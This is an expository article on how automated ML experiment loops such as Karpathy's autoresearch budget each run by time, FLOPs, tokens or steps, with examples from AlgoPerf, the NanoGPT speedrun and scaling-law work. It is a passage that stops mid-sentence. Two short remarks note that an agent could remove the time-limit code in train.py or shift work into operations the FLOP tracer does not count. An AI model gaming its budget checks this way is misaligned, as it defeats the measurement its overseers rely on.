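# Wall-clock, FLOP, token and step budgets in automated machine learning experiments

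## What an automated experiment loop does and what a budget fixes

An automated experiment loop improves a machine learning program by trial and error, without a person choosing each trial. An AI agent, a large language model that can edit files and run commands, changes the code that trains a small model. The edited code then trains a model from scratch and scores it. The agent keeps the change if the score beats the best so far, discards it if not, and tries another.

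Almost any model improves if it trains for longer, so an automated experiment loop needs a budget, which is a rule for when each training run stops. The loop's designer can set the budget in seconds, arithmetic operations, tokens of text or model updates (steps). These quantities do not stay in fixed proportion to one another, so a change that improves results under one budget can worsen them under another.

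### One cycle of autoresearch

Several later benchmarks and agent systems build on *autoresearch*, a small public code repository that Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that the agent ran 700 experiments in an early two-day session and found 20 changes that helped. The 20 changes together made training 11% faster on a somewhat larger model.

Three files matter. The first, prepare.py, holds the data pipeline, the fixed constants and the function that scores a model, and the agent may not change it. The second, train.py, contains the model, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the model's weights) and the training loop in about 630 lines. The agent may change anything in this file, including model size, batch size, architecture and learning rates. The third, program.md, is a page of plain-English instructions that a human writes.

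A session begins with a run of the unmodified training script, train.py, which sets the score to beat. The agent then picks an idea, edits train.py and records the change as a git commit. It runs the script, which trains a new model for 300 seconds on a single GPU, evaluates it on held-out text and prints the score. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the commit and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the previous version. If a run crashes, the agent may fix a simple bug, or log the failure and move on. It is instructed to continue until a human interrupts. At five minutes a run, it can complete about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight.

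Most of the ideas the agent tries fail. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, a tutorial on the method, describes one session on an H100, an Nvidia data-center GPU, in which the agent ran 126 experiments, kept 23 and discarded 102. The remaining one crashed. The score went from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

That score is validation bits per byte (BPB), and lower is better. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), which uses the same training file, calculates BPB by summing the losses over the validation text, dividing by its length in bytes, and dividing by ln 2 to convert to bits.

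BPB = Σ loss ÷ (ln 2 × Σ bytes)

A model with an average loss of 2.8 per token, on tokens that average four bytes, scores 2.8 ÷ (0.693 × 4), or about 1.01. Loss is measured per byte because the agent might change how text is split into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so loss per token would penalise a program that uses them, whereas the number of bytes in the validation text is the same however it is split.

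### Why Karpathy fixed the time

Karpathy gives two reasons for the five-minute limit. It makes experiments "directly comparable regardless of what the agent changes", and it leads the search to the best model that a particular machine can train in that time. Karpathy acknowledges the drawback that results from different machines are not comparable.

The drawback follows from the second advantage. A search that adapts a program to one GPU will favour whatever that GPU does quickly, and other GPUs are fast at different things. The first advantage also needs some care, because two 300-second runs may differ severalfold in how much text the model read and how much arithmetic the chip did. Supporters of the various budgets disagree about whether equal time is the right basis for comparison.

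### What the timer includes

The 300 seconds cover only training. Karpathy's clock excludes startup, compilation (when the software translates the model into optimised GPU code) and the final evaluation, which runs after the training loop ends. The script therefore prints both the training time and the total time. A sample printout in *Autoresearch – In-Depth Codebase Guide* shows 300.1 seconds for training and 320.5 seconds in total.

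The first updates are slow and unrepresentative because compilation happens during them. In the code listing in techntrek's *Karpathy's autoresearch* (2026), the stopping test takes effect only after step 10. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research agents that runs on Karpathy's code, uses a timer that skips the first ten updates. The timer then counts each update in full and waits at each boundary for the GPU to finish its queued work, since it would otherwise stop too early.

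*Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) instead times the whole process, from launch to exit, with a cut-off at 1,500 seconds. The choice of timer affects which changes count as improvements. If an edit adds 30 seconds of compilation but makes every later update slightly faster, it is a pure gain under Karpathy's timer, which excludes compilation. Under the launch-to-exit timer, the edit helps only if the faster updates save more than 30 seconds in total. A complete description of a wall-clock budget therefore includes the hardware and the points at which the timer starts and stops.

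The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also depends on the elapsed share of the 300 seconds, as techntrek shows. By default, it stays level for the first half of the run and then falls steadily to zero. A slow candidate that completes 200 updates and a fast one that completes 800 both finish this schedule, which helps make the comparison fair. Tying the schedule to time also makes every candidate a program for training a model in exactly five minutes.

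The protected file sets the time limit, but the code that enforces it is in train.py, according to the code notes *karpathy/autoresearch*. Only the instructions keep the agent from removing that code. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test task, explicitly lists the time limit, the validation size and the scoring function among the things the agent must not change.

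### Five quantities and the identity that links them

A step is one update of the model's weights by the optimizer, whatever its size or duration. In autoresearch, a step covers 524,288 (2^19) tokens by default. The GPU cannot process that many at once, so it processes two batches of 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, one after the other, and adds up the results before making the update.

Tokens consumed means all the tokens the model processes in training, including repeated passes over the same text, so a run can consume more tokens than its dataset contains.

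FLOPs are floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that make up training. Bartoldson, Kailkhura and Blalock (2022), in *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning*, note that FLOPs have no formal, universal definition, so a FLOP budget depends on how they are counted. FLOPs measure the amount of work, and FLOP/s, or FLOPs per second, measures its speed. One teraFLOP/s (TFLOP/s) is 10^12 FLOP/s.

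Throughput is the number of tokens a program processes per second on a given machine. Utilisation is the FLOP/s the program achieves divided by the chip's maximum FLOP/s. No real program reaches 100% utilisation, because the chip also spends time moving data and waiting.

One identity connects these quantities:

time = steps × tokens per step × FLOPs per token ÷ achieved FLOP/s

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of tokens consumed. Multiplying that by FLOPs per token gives the run's total FLOPs, and dividing by the rate gives its time in seconds. Bartoldson and colleagues write total training time more generally as the sum of the times of the individual steps, which reduces to this identity when all steps take the same time.

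Chen and colleagues ran the reference program of Auto-Research Arena for 600 timed seconds on one Nvidia A100, a GPU one generation older than the H100. The run took 761 steps, used 398.98 million tokens and needed 239.08 million FLOPs per token.

- Tokens per step: 398.98 million ÷ 761 = 524,288, the default given above.
- Total arithmetic: 398.98 million × 239.08 million ≈ 9.5 × 10^16 FLOPs.
- Throughput: 398.98 million ÷ 600 ≈ 665,000 tokens per second.
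- Achieved rate: 9.5 × 10^16 ÷ 600 ≈ 159 TFLOP/s.
- Utilisation: the A100's peak is 312 TFLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic that the program mostly uses, so 159 ÷ 312 ≈ 51%.

The last three figures are slightly too high. The count of 761 steps includes ten that the timer skips, so the 600 seconds cover only 751 steps. Using 751 steps lowers the achieved rate to about 157 TFLOP/s and utilisation to about 50%. The ten untimed steps are 1.3% of this run. They would be about 2.6% of a 300-second run at the same speed, and the share grows as steps get longer.

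According to the codebase guide, autoresearch prints utilisation as a percentage of an H100's peak throughput. On an A100, the printed figure is about a third of the true one unless someone corrects the constant.

### What a fixed term leaves free

A budget fixes one quantity in the identity, or a product of several, and the agent can still change the rest. Each row of the table holds a different quantity from the reference run above constant. The examples assume that the achieved FLOP/s stays at its reference value, except where the agent changes the speed itself.

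| Budget | What can still change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 600 seconds | Steps, tokens per step, FLOPs per token, speed | Halve the FLOPs per token: the model reads 798 million tokens instead of 399 million |
| 9.5 × 10^16 FLOPs | Speed and time; how the work divides between model size and tokens | Run at half the speed: the same training takes 1,200 seconds, with no penalty |
| 398.98 million tokens | FLOPs per token, speed, time, number of steps | Double the FLOPs per token: twice the arithmetic, in 1,200 seconds |
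| 761 steps | Tokens per step, FLOPs per token, speed, time | Double the tokens per step: 798 million tokens, in 1,200 seconds |

Under a time budget, an agent can improve the score by making the code faster as well as by improving the learning method. If an agent raised the utilisation of the reference program from 51% to 60%, the run would complete about 896 steps instead of 761, and the score would very probably improve even with the same model and optimizer. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes this effect in a language-model training task with a fixed time limit, where faster code leaves time to train on more tokens. Under a FLOP, token or step budget, such a change would not improve the score.

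The changes that Karpathy's agent found fall on both sides of this line. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* lists halving the batch among the largest gains of the 126-experiment session. With half as many tokens per step, a run of fixed length fits in about twice as many steps, provided that throughput holds up. Under a step budget, the same edit would have halved the amount of training text and might well have made the result worse. Another large gain came from adding a ninth layer to an eight-layer model at about the same width. The extra layer adds FLOPs to every token, which uses up time in a fixed-length run, but the deeper model still did better. A token or step budget would not have counted those extra FLOPs.

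The list also includes a higher learning rate for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), a different constant in the position encoding and a small amount of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. These edits barely change any term of the identity, so at a given run length, each would get nearly the same result under all four budgets. The choice of budget therefore matters mostly for changes to size, batch and speed.

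The terms are not fully independent. A smaller model or batch can leave parts of the GPU idle, which lowers the achieved rate, so halving the FLOPs per token seldom doubles the throughput. The identity still holds after such a change, but the rate has to be measured again.

For conventional tuning, Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* advises choosing one maximum number of steps for all trials in a study. If the trials differ only in, say, the learning rate, equal steps also mean equal tokens, equal FLOPs and nearly equal time. This is no longer guaranteed when an agent is allowed to rewrite the whole training file.

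A person comparing two runs can look at several quantities at once. In nanochat, the larger project that autoresearch simplifies, Karpathy recommends plotting BPB against steps, training time and training FLOPs. But an unattended agent that must keep or revert a change every five minutes needs a rule chosen in advance.

### Fixed budget and fixed target

Autoresearch makes a fixed-budget comparison, in which all candidates get the same amount of time and the best final score wins. In a fixed-target comparison, all candidates must reach the same score, and the one that uses the least time wins. Bartoldson and colleagues define speedup the second way, as the baseline's time divided by the time the new method needs to reach a given quality.

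The best-known fixed-target contest is the NanoGPT speedrun. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes the goal of the contest as training a language model to a set validation loss on eight H100s as fast as possible. A fixed-target contest can measure any resource, not only time. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents on a version that counts steps to a validation loss of 3.28. The baseline qualified for the leaderboard at 3,250 steps but passed the company's stricter check only at 3,290. The result of a fixed-target comparison therefore depends in part on what counts as reaching the target.

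Karpathy's work contains both kinds. The nanochat documentation includes a leaderboard for the time needed on eight H100s to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of standard tests. The 11% that Kahn reports comes from this leaderboard, where the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. A saving of 13 minutes out of 121 is easier to interpret than a drop in BPB from 0.9979 to 0.9697, which is hard to judge without experience of the scale.

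A fixed budget is easier to use in an automated loop than a fixed target, because the length of each run is known in advance and every run that does not crash produces a score. A candidate that never reaches the target produces no score, so a fixed-target loop also needs a cap on run length. It also has to check the score during training. Chen and colleagues, who use targets for some of their tasks, check it every 30 seconds of training.

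### Run budget and search budget

The 300 seconds are a run budget, the amount that one training run may use. The search budget is the total for the whole search. Autoresearch sets no search budget; the agent continues until someone stops it. Chen and colleagues limit each run to 600 seconds and each search to 100 experiments. The reference program's run counts toward the 100, as does any run that crashes after the GPU has started work. An agent therefore has at most 99 attempts at an improvement, and crashes from careless code use them up.

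The run and search budgets can be measured differently, and the search budget may include overhead that the run timer ignores. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), where agents work on eight A100s, the clock starts when the agent launches and stops when it finishes or the time runs out. The agent decides how to divide that time between training and validation. Slow compilation, long evaluations and the agent's deliberation all count against the limit.

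In autoresearch these costs are easy to overlook. According to the tutorial, the 126-experiment session took about 10.5 hours. That is exactly 126 times five minutes, so the figure probably leaves out everything except training. According to the codebase guide, a full cycle takes five to seven minutes, so ten hours allow 85 to 120 experiments.

A fixed search budget allows fewer runs if each run is longer. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest model that met a loose quality limit, dividing 20 GPU-hours of training in four ways, from 60 candidates at 1,200 seconds each to 12 candidates at 6,000 seconds each. The search with the shortest runs found the smallest model, and those with longer runs found larger models with better BPB. They ran only one search per division, and run length, number of candidates and final quality all varied together, so the comparison does not identify a best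 division.

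## The case for wall-clock time

People who train models pay for machines by the hour, so a time budget measures what they are billed for. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduced, Karpathy puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour. By January 2026, nanochat could reach a higher score on the same set of tests in 3.04 hours on eight H100s, for about $73. On any one machine, cost is proportional to time, so the program that finishes first is also the cheapest. The ratio of cost to time can differ widely between machines. From the first of these runs to the second, the time fell 55-fold and the cost about 600-fold.

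Elapsed time also includes the time a GPU spends moving data and, when several GPUs train one model, the time they spend exchanging results before each update. A FLOP count includes neither, and a step count also leaves out the arithmetic. A method with slow steps can therefore look good when measured by FLOPs or steps, but not when measured by elapsed time.

Muon, an optimizer that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, adjusts the momentum matrix (a running average of recent gradients) before each update so that the update changes the weights about equally in every direction. The exact calculation uses a singular value decomposition, which is slow on a GPU. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, writes that an optimizer built this way would have been too slow to be useful. Muon instead approximates the result with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which add less than 2% to training time in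 the speedrun. The exact and approximate versions should learn about equally well per step, so under a step budget there would be no reason to prefer the fast one.

A change that makes each training step less effective can still be worthwhile under a wall-clock budget if it makes the steps fast enough. The nanochat documentation recommends training in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) on GPUs that support it. Each step is then slightly less effective but much faster, for a net gain. Since FP8 does not reduce the number of operations, the change would look worse under a FLOP, token or step budget.

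### How AlgoPerf specifies a time comparison

AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, compares training algorithms by the time they need to reach a target. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* because they believed the lack of a convincing way to compare training algorithms had stalled progress on them. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) report the latest results and call the choice of time over steps a central tenet of the design, because time represents how a method performs in real use, whereas a step count does not account for the computation each step requires.

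A time result is hard to interpret unless the rules fix everything else that affects speed. AlgoPerf fixes the hardware, currently four A100s, and nine training tasks, called workloads, each with its own model, dataset and validation target. The language model must reach a perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) of 22.3, and ResNet-50, an image classifier, must reach an error rate of 22.6%.

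Entrants supply five functions, which set up the optimizer, update the weights, select the data, choose the batch size and prepare the model for evaluation. Entrants cannot change the model, so a faster architecture does not count as a better algorithm. Batch size is the only setting they may choose separately for each workload, which lets each method make full use of the GPUs' memory.

Tuning needs a rule too, because a method that wins only after a long search for good settings may cost more overall. AlgoPerf has two tracks:

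- External tuning: entrants supply a range of settings that is the same for all workloads. The organisers try several samples from it on each workload and count the best.
- Self-tuning: entrants supply one configuration for all nine workloads. The method may adjust its own settings during training, but any time it spends trying them out counts.

Each workload also has a time limit. Kasimbeg and colleagues adjusted the limits after the previous competition and recalibrated them when AlgoPerf moved from eight V100s, an older Nvidia GPU, to four A100s. The base limits run from 2,745 seconds for reconstructing MRI scans to 64,292 seconds for a vision transformer (ViT), another image classifier. The self-tuning track allows 1.5 times as long. A self-tuning submission that missed every target would occupy the four GPUs for about 111 hours in a single pass through the workloads. *Accelerating Neural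 Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes scoring each workload by the median of five such passes, which is more checking than an overnight loop of five-minute runs has time for.

AlgoPerf uses performance profiles to combine results across workloads into one score. For each submission, the organisers calculate the share of workloads on which it reached the target within τ times the fastest submission's time. They repeat this for all values of τ from 1 up to a maximum. The score is the area under the resulting curve, scaled so that a submission that was fastest on every workload gets 1.0.

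On the language-modelling workload, for example, the fastest submissions took about 3.6 hours and the baseline took about 5.7 hours, or 1.6 times as long. The baseline therefore counts as successful at τ = 2 but not at τ = 1.5. A submission that misses the target gets no credit for that workload, even if it came close.

### Which methods reached the targets

The 2026 results cover 13 self-tuning submissions, written in the neural network frameworks PyTorch and JAX. The table shows eight of them. Kasimbeg and colleagues also re-scored every submission by the number of steps needed to reach the target, and the last column gives that ranking.

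| Submission | Targets reached (of 9) | Time score | Rank by time | Rank by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.568 | 1 | 1 |
| AdEMAMix, equivalent to AdamW (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.519 | 2 | 2 |
| NAdamW baseline (JAX) | 5 | 0.451 | 4 | 4 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 0.441 | 5 | 6 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 4 | 0.423 | 6 | 5 |
| Muon (JAX) | 3 | 0.285 | 10 | 9 |
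| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 3 | 0.246 | 12 | 11 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo (JAX) | 2 | 0.130 | 13 | 13 |

The other five submissions reached four or five targets each, and none of the 13 reached the target for ResNet-50.

The winner, Schedule-Free AdamW, is a variant of the standard optimizer AdamW. It averages the weights over the course of training instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule, so the length of the run does not have to be known in advance. Version 2 also makes an extra forward pass every third step, to correct statistics that some models use to normalise their activations. That pass adds to the wall-clock time but not to the step count, and the method still came first when measured by wall-clock time.

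Methods that need more computation per step can still win a comparison based on time. Distributed Shampoo was the external-tuning winner in the previous competition, although, like Muon, it does extra matrix calculations to improve each update.

When Kasimbeg and colleagues ranked submissions by steps instead of time, no submission moved by more than one place. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the choice of measure does not matter, because they had no data from after the time limits. A method that ran out of time therefore counts as a failure in the step ranking too. Submissions also used different batch sizes, so their steps did not cover equal amounts of data.

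The choice of target changed the ranking much more. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10% easier, AdEMAMix rose from twelfth place to second, the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 rose from fifth to first, and the original winner fell to third.

### Why the same method scores differently in JAX and PyTorch

Kasimbeg and colleagues also compare each submission's time per step with that of the NAdamW baseline. The JAX version of Muon takes 1.96 times as long as the baseline on a model that predicts advertising clicks, 1.39 times as long on a translation model and 1.01 times as long on a model of molecules. Most of the click model's weights are in very large matrices, which Muon is slow to process. The speedrun's figure of under 2% therefore applies to one particular model, and Muon's overhead can be far larger on others.

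Differences between frameworks can be larger still. The JAX and PyTorch versions of Schedule-Free AdamW v2 share their main settings. On DeepSpeech, a speech-recognition model, a step takes 1.04 times the baseline's time in JAX but 0.19 times in PyTorch, so PyTorch is about 5.5 times as fast. On ResNet-50, by contrast, a PyTorch step takes 2.4 times as long as a JAX step.

Kasimbeg and colleagues can explain part of this. DeepSpeech uses LSTM layers, which process a sequence one element at a time. The organisers disabled a faster JAX implementation of these layers because a bug made it calculate gradients incorrectly. They are still investigating why JAX is so much faster on ResNet-50 and the vision transformer.

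These gaps can decide whether a method reaches a target. The PyTorch version reached the DeepSpeech target after 76% of the time limit. The JAX version missed it, and would have needed more than four times the limit to run the same number of steps. On the vision transformer, the JAX version reached the target after 88% of the limit and the PyTorch version failed. PyTorch steps take 1.7 times as long there, which would be enough to cause the failure. But the PyTorch runs also levelled off at about 65% accuracy, well short of the 77% target, so slow steps may not be the only cause.

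Muon's two versions differ for another reason. The JAX version repeats the full matrix calculation on every GPU. The PyTorch version divides the matrices among the GPUs, overlaps the calculation with communication and uses 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. It scored 0.423, against 0.285 for JAX. To find out why, Kasimbeg and colleagues changed one factor at a time:

- Moving the JAX design and settings to PyTorch raised the score by 0.012.
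- Dividing the work among the GPUs added 0.017.
- Switching to the settings chosen for the PyTorch version added 0.109.

Nearly four-fifths of the gap therefore came from tuning. The engineering also mattered, and it mattered more with the better settings, where going back to the undivided version lowered the score by 0.040.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun lets entrants change far more than AlgoPerf does. They may change the architecture, the optimizer, the batch size and the low-level GPU code, but they must use eight H100s and reach a loss of 3.28 or lower on the FineWeb validation set, a sample of web text. That target matches Karpathy's 2024 reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model, which took 45 minutes.

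Jordan also states the target as a probability. The model must assign a probability of at least e^(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation set. This definition lets entrants evaluate at any sequence length.

As of February 2025, the rules had three main conditions. Entrants could not alter the stream of training or validation tokens. They had to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that their average loss met the target. They also could not add settings to the PyTorch compiler. Jordan introduced the last condition because compilation is untimed, and one setting saved about three seconds of training but required about 25 minutes of compilation. The new condition and a change to the untimed warm-up raised the record at the time from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, although the training method had not changed.

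The condition on tokens also excluded a run of 2.77 minutes, which would have been a record. Its author used a tokenizer with a vocabulary about half the size, which made the model smaller and faster to train.

A better learning rate and position encoding cut the record time to 31.4 minutes in June 2024, and Muon cut it to 24.9 minutes that October. By January 2025 it was under three minutes. METR counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, and notes that this history omits failed attempts.

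*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the later records, which fell to 67.56 seconds and then 39.9 seconds. In October 2026, Brunborg reported a new record of 6.7 seconds, about 400 times faster than the original 45 minutes. The method gives the model hints from a lookup table of the tokens that most often follow each short sequence in the training data. Brunborg builds the table on the machine's CPUs, which earlier entrants had left mostly idle.

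That record shows one way wall-clock time differs from a count of work. The eight-GPU machine costs the same per hour whether or not its CPUs are busy, so using them adds no cost as long as nothing else has to wait. The table covers 37 billion tokens, more than three times as many as the original 45-minute run trained on. A token budget would need a rule for whether to count them.

The early records also included token counts. The 45-minute run used 10 billion tokens and the three-minute run used 0.73 billion, so throughput rose only from about 3.7 million to 4.1 million tokens per second. Nearly all of the fifteenfold saving in time came from needing fewer tokens. Faster code may have contributed more than the throughput figures suggest, because it also had to offset the extra work per token that some of the new components added.

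A contest with a fixed time limit needs similar rules. Mintlify's *record submissions* describes one in which entrants get ten minutes of training on eight H100s and the best score wins. Evaluation has a separate ten-minute limit, so entrants cannot move unlimited work from training to evaluation. A new record must beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats (units of loss measured with the natural logarithm), again with p < 0.01.

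### MLPerf Training

MLPerf Training, which MLCommons also runs, is an industry benchmark that measures time to target. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies enter whole systems, and the result is the time each system takes to train a given model to a given quality. Entrants in the closed division must use a model equivalent to the reference and may tune only certain settings, while those in the open division may change the model.

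The closed division mainly compares machines and the software that runs on them. AlgoPerf holds the machine and the model constant to compare training algorithms. Autoresearch is closest to the speedrun, since the machine and the data stay the same and almost everything else can change.

### Whether a clock can judge an idea

The main objection to wall-clock time is that the result depends on the code and the chip as well as on the idea under test. In the speedrun, an upgrade to PyTorch 2.5 cut the record from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes in October 2024. Another upgrade in 2025 saved 2.4%, according to Brunborg's list, while adopting NorMuon, a modified form of Muon, saved 0.6%. Judged by time alone, updating a library would look like a bigger advance than improving the optimizer.

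AlgoPerf's rules remove only some of this mixture. Its second-place submission is named after AdEMAMix, a method that adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. The entrants set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the workloads call for only about 8,000 to 113,000. The slower average therefore had little effect, and the submission behaved like a well-tuned AdamW. The clock measured the program correctly, but the result is weak evidence about AdEMAMix. Measuring in steps would have had the same problem.

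Defenders of wall-clock time can reply that training time in practice also depends on both the optimizer and the speed of the code. Anyone who trains DeepSpeech in JAX has to wait for the slow LSTM layers, however good the optimizer is. A method that needs specialised code to be fast really is slower for people who do not have that code. This reply is convincing for someone choosing a program to run on the same hardware and software as the test.

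The case for wall-clock time is less convincing for someone deciding which ideas deserve more work. On the click-prediction model, a Muon step takes 1.96 times the baseline's time in JAX and 1.24 times in PyTorch. Schedule-Free AdamW v2 takes almost the same time per step in both frameworks on that model, so most of Muon's improvement probably comes from better engineering of the same idea. A test of the JAX version alone would have made Muon look much slower than it needs to be.

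Automated loops often face this second situation. An agent in autoresearch usually judges an idea by one run of a quickly written first version. If that version runs slowly, the agent may discard a good idea, because the rule for keeping a change does not use the utilisation figure that might reveal the slow code.

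## The case for counting FLOPs

If every candidate may use the same number of FLOPs, slow code is not penalized. An agent's rough first version of an idea gets as much training as a polished version that does the same arithmetic faster. A FLOP budget is also the same on every machine, so people with different GPUs could compare their results, which they can't do under Karpathy's five-minute limit.

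A FLOP budget gives each candidate its own token budget. The loop calculates a program's FLOPs per token, divides the total budget by that figure and trains on the resulting number of tokens. The reference program of Auto-Research Arena needs 239.08 million FLOPs per token, so with a budget of 9.54 × 10^16 FLOPs it trains on 399 million tokens. A candidate that needs only 150 million per token would train on 636 million. The number of steps is known before the run starts but the running time is not, so an unattended loop still needs a time limit to stop a very slow candidate from running all night.

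### Separating ideas from hardware

*Green AI* (Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) argues that papers should report the computational work behind a result as well as its accuracy, using a measure that is stable across laboratories, years and machines. Elapsed time is not, because it depends on the hardware, the number of cores and any other jobs on the machine. These factors hinder "the decoupling of modeling contributions from hardware improvements".

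Their alternative assigns a cost to additions and multiplications and calculates the cost of every larger operation from those two. They prefer it for three reasons: the count reflects the work a machine does and so relates to the energy it uses, it does not depend on the hardware, and it correlates strongly with running time. Later measurements show that the third reason is the weakest.

Schwartz and colleagues also acknowledge that a FLOP count ignores memory use and that two implementations of the same model can do different amounts of arithmetic. A FLOP budget therefore rewards some good engineering, because a program that avoids unnecessary calculations can train on more text.

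Unlike a token budget, a FLOP budget also counts extra computation per token. Chen and colleagues combined ideas from many searches into one program and trained it for an hour, reaching a training loss of 2.544. The reference program reached 2.675 after the same number of tokens and 2.617 after the same number of FLOPs. The gain was therefore 44% smaller at equal FLOPs than at equal tokens.

### Forecasting large runs from small ones

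FLOPs are also the usual unit of compute in scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's loss falls as its size, data and training compute grow. Researchers use these formulas to decide how to divide a compute budget C between N parameters (the model's adjustable weights) and D training tokens. The usual approximation is C = 6ND.

The IsoFLOP method finds experimentally how best to divide a compute budget C between model size N and training tokens. Researchers fix C and train models of several sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens. A plot of loss against size is U-shaped because small models lack capacity and large ones are trained on too little text. The lowest point gives the best size for that budget. Researchers repeat this at several budgets and fit a power law, N ∝ C^a, to the best sizes. The exponent a shows how quickly model size should grow as compute increases.

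Saunders, Ren and He (*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, 2026) applied the method to models whose neurons send all-or-nothing signals. At their smallest budget, 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, models with 58, 92, 139 and 215 million parameters reached losses of 3.80, 3.70, 3.74 and 3.89. They used results from four budgets up to 10^19 FLOPs to predict a loss of 2.74 for a run of 10^20 FLOPs, and the actual loss was 2.76.

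Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its experiments as they happen, has made a forecast at a much larger scale. Before training a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token, the team announced a predicted loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The final loss was lower than predicted. A forecast based on training time would have needed revising whenever the chips or software changed.

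Marin also hosts a speedrun whose contributors test ideas at more than one model size. In *Qwen 3 speedruns (QK Norm, Muon)*, Xu trained four models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using the same configurations as earlier runs of a different architecture. Results at four sizes can show whether an advantage grows or shrinks with scale, whereas an autoresearch session usually tests an idea at only one size.

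### Two counts of the same program

There are two common ways to count training FLOPs. The first is the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. When a model processes a token, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. The backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, takes about twice as many, for a total of six.

The second way is to trace the program as it runs and add up the operations. Chen and colleagues do this for the forward and backward passes of the uncompiled model. Their tool counts matrix multiplications, convolutions and attention. It leaves out the optimizer's update, normalisation and elementwise operations (those that act on each number separately).

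The reference program has 50.33 million parameters, so the formula gives 302 million FLOPs per token, 26% more than the 239.08 million in the trace. The table reconstructs the difference from autoresearch's default settings of eight layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The reconstruction matches both the published parameter count and the traced total.

| Part of the model | Parameters (millions) | Formula (million FLOPs per token) | Trace (million FLOPs per token) |
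|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding table | 4.2 | 25.2 | 0 |
| Four value-embedding tables | 16.8 | 100.7 | 0 |
| Weight matrices in the eight layers | 25.2 | 151.0 | 151.0 |
| Output layer | 4.2 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
| Attention between tokens | 0 | 0 | 62.9 |
| Total | 50.3 | 302.0 | 239.1 |

The formula overcounts the FLOPs for embedding tables. Each table stores one vector per vocabulary item, and the program looks up the vector it needs without multiplying anything. Autoresearch has an input table and four more that feed vectors into the attention of every second layer. These five tables add 125.8 million FLOPs to the formula's result, but the program does almost no arithmetic for them.

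The formula also omits part of attention, the operation that lets each token draw on earlier ones, because comparing two tokens takes multiplications that involve no stored weights. Each layer adds 12 × width × window FLOPs per token, where the window is the number of earlier tokens the layer can reach. Six layers have a window of 1,024 and two have 2,048, which adds 62.9 million FLOPs per token across all eight. By convention, this figure assumes a full window for every token, although tokens near the start of a sequence have fewer earlier tokens to attend to. Counting only the pairs that the model uses would lower the overall total to about 217 million.

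The method of counting FLOPs affects which changes an agent will keep. If the budget were 9.54 × 10^16 FLOPs by the formula, the reference program would have to stop after 316 million tokens instead of 399 million. Removing an embedding table would let a candidate train on more tokens under the formula but not under the trace. Widening every attention window to 2,048 would raise the traced count by 16% but leave the formula's count unchanged.

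Weight sharing causes a larger discrepancy. In a search for smaller models, Chen and colleagues' agents found a design that stores one layer and applies it eight times. The formula counts that layer's weights once, although the program performs the layer's arithmetic eight times.

Neither method counts the optimizer's own work, so the exact matrix calculation that Jordan rejected as too slow for Muon would add nothing to either count. Tracing is the better basis for a loop in which an agent may redesign the model, because it counts the program's operations instead of relying on the model's parameter count. But it misses any operation that isn't on its list, and an agent could move work into those operations.

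### How a counting rule changed advice on model size

A well-known disagreement about scaling laws came partly from a difference in counting. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 study, known as Chinchilla, found C^0.50. With 100 times the compute, the first rule makes the model 29 times as large and the training text only 3.5 times as long, while the second multiplies both by 10. Developers who followed the first rule built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

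Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters out of both model size and compute. They tested this on five very small models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters in total. For the same training runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

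The reason is that the two parts of a model grow at different rates. If depth increases in proportion to width, the weights in the layers grow as the cube of the width, but the embedding table grows only in proportion to it. Pearce and Song therefore write

total parameters = N + ωN^(1/3)

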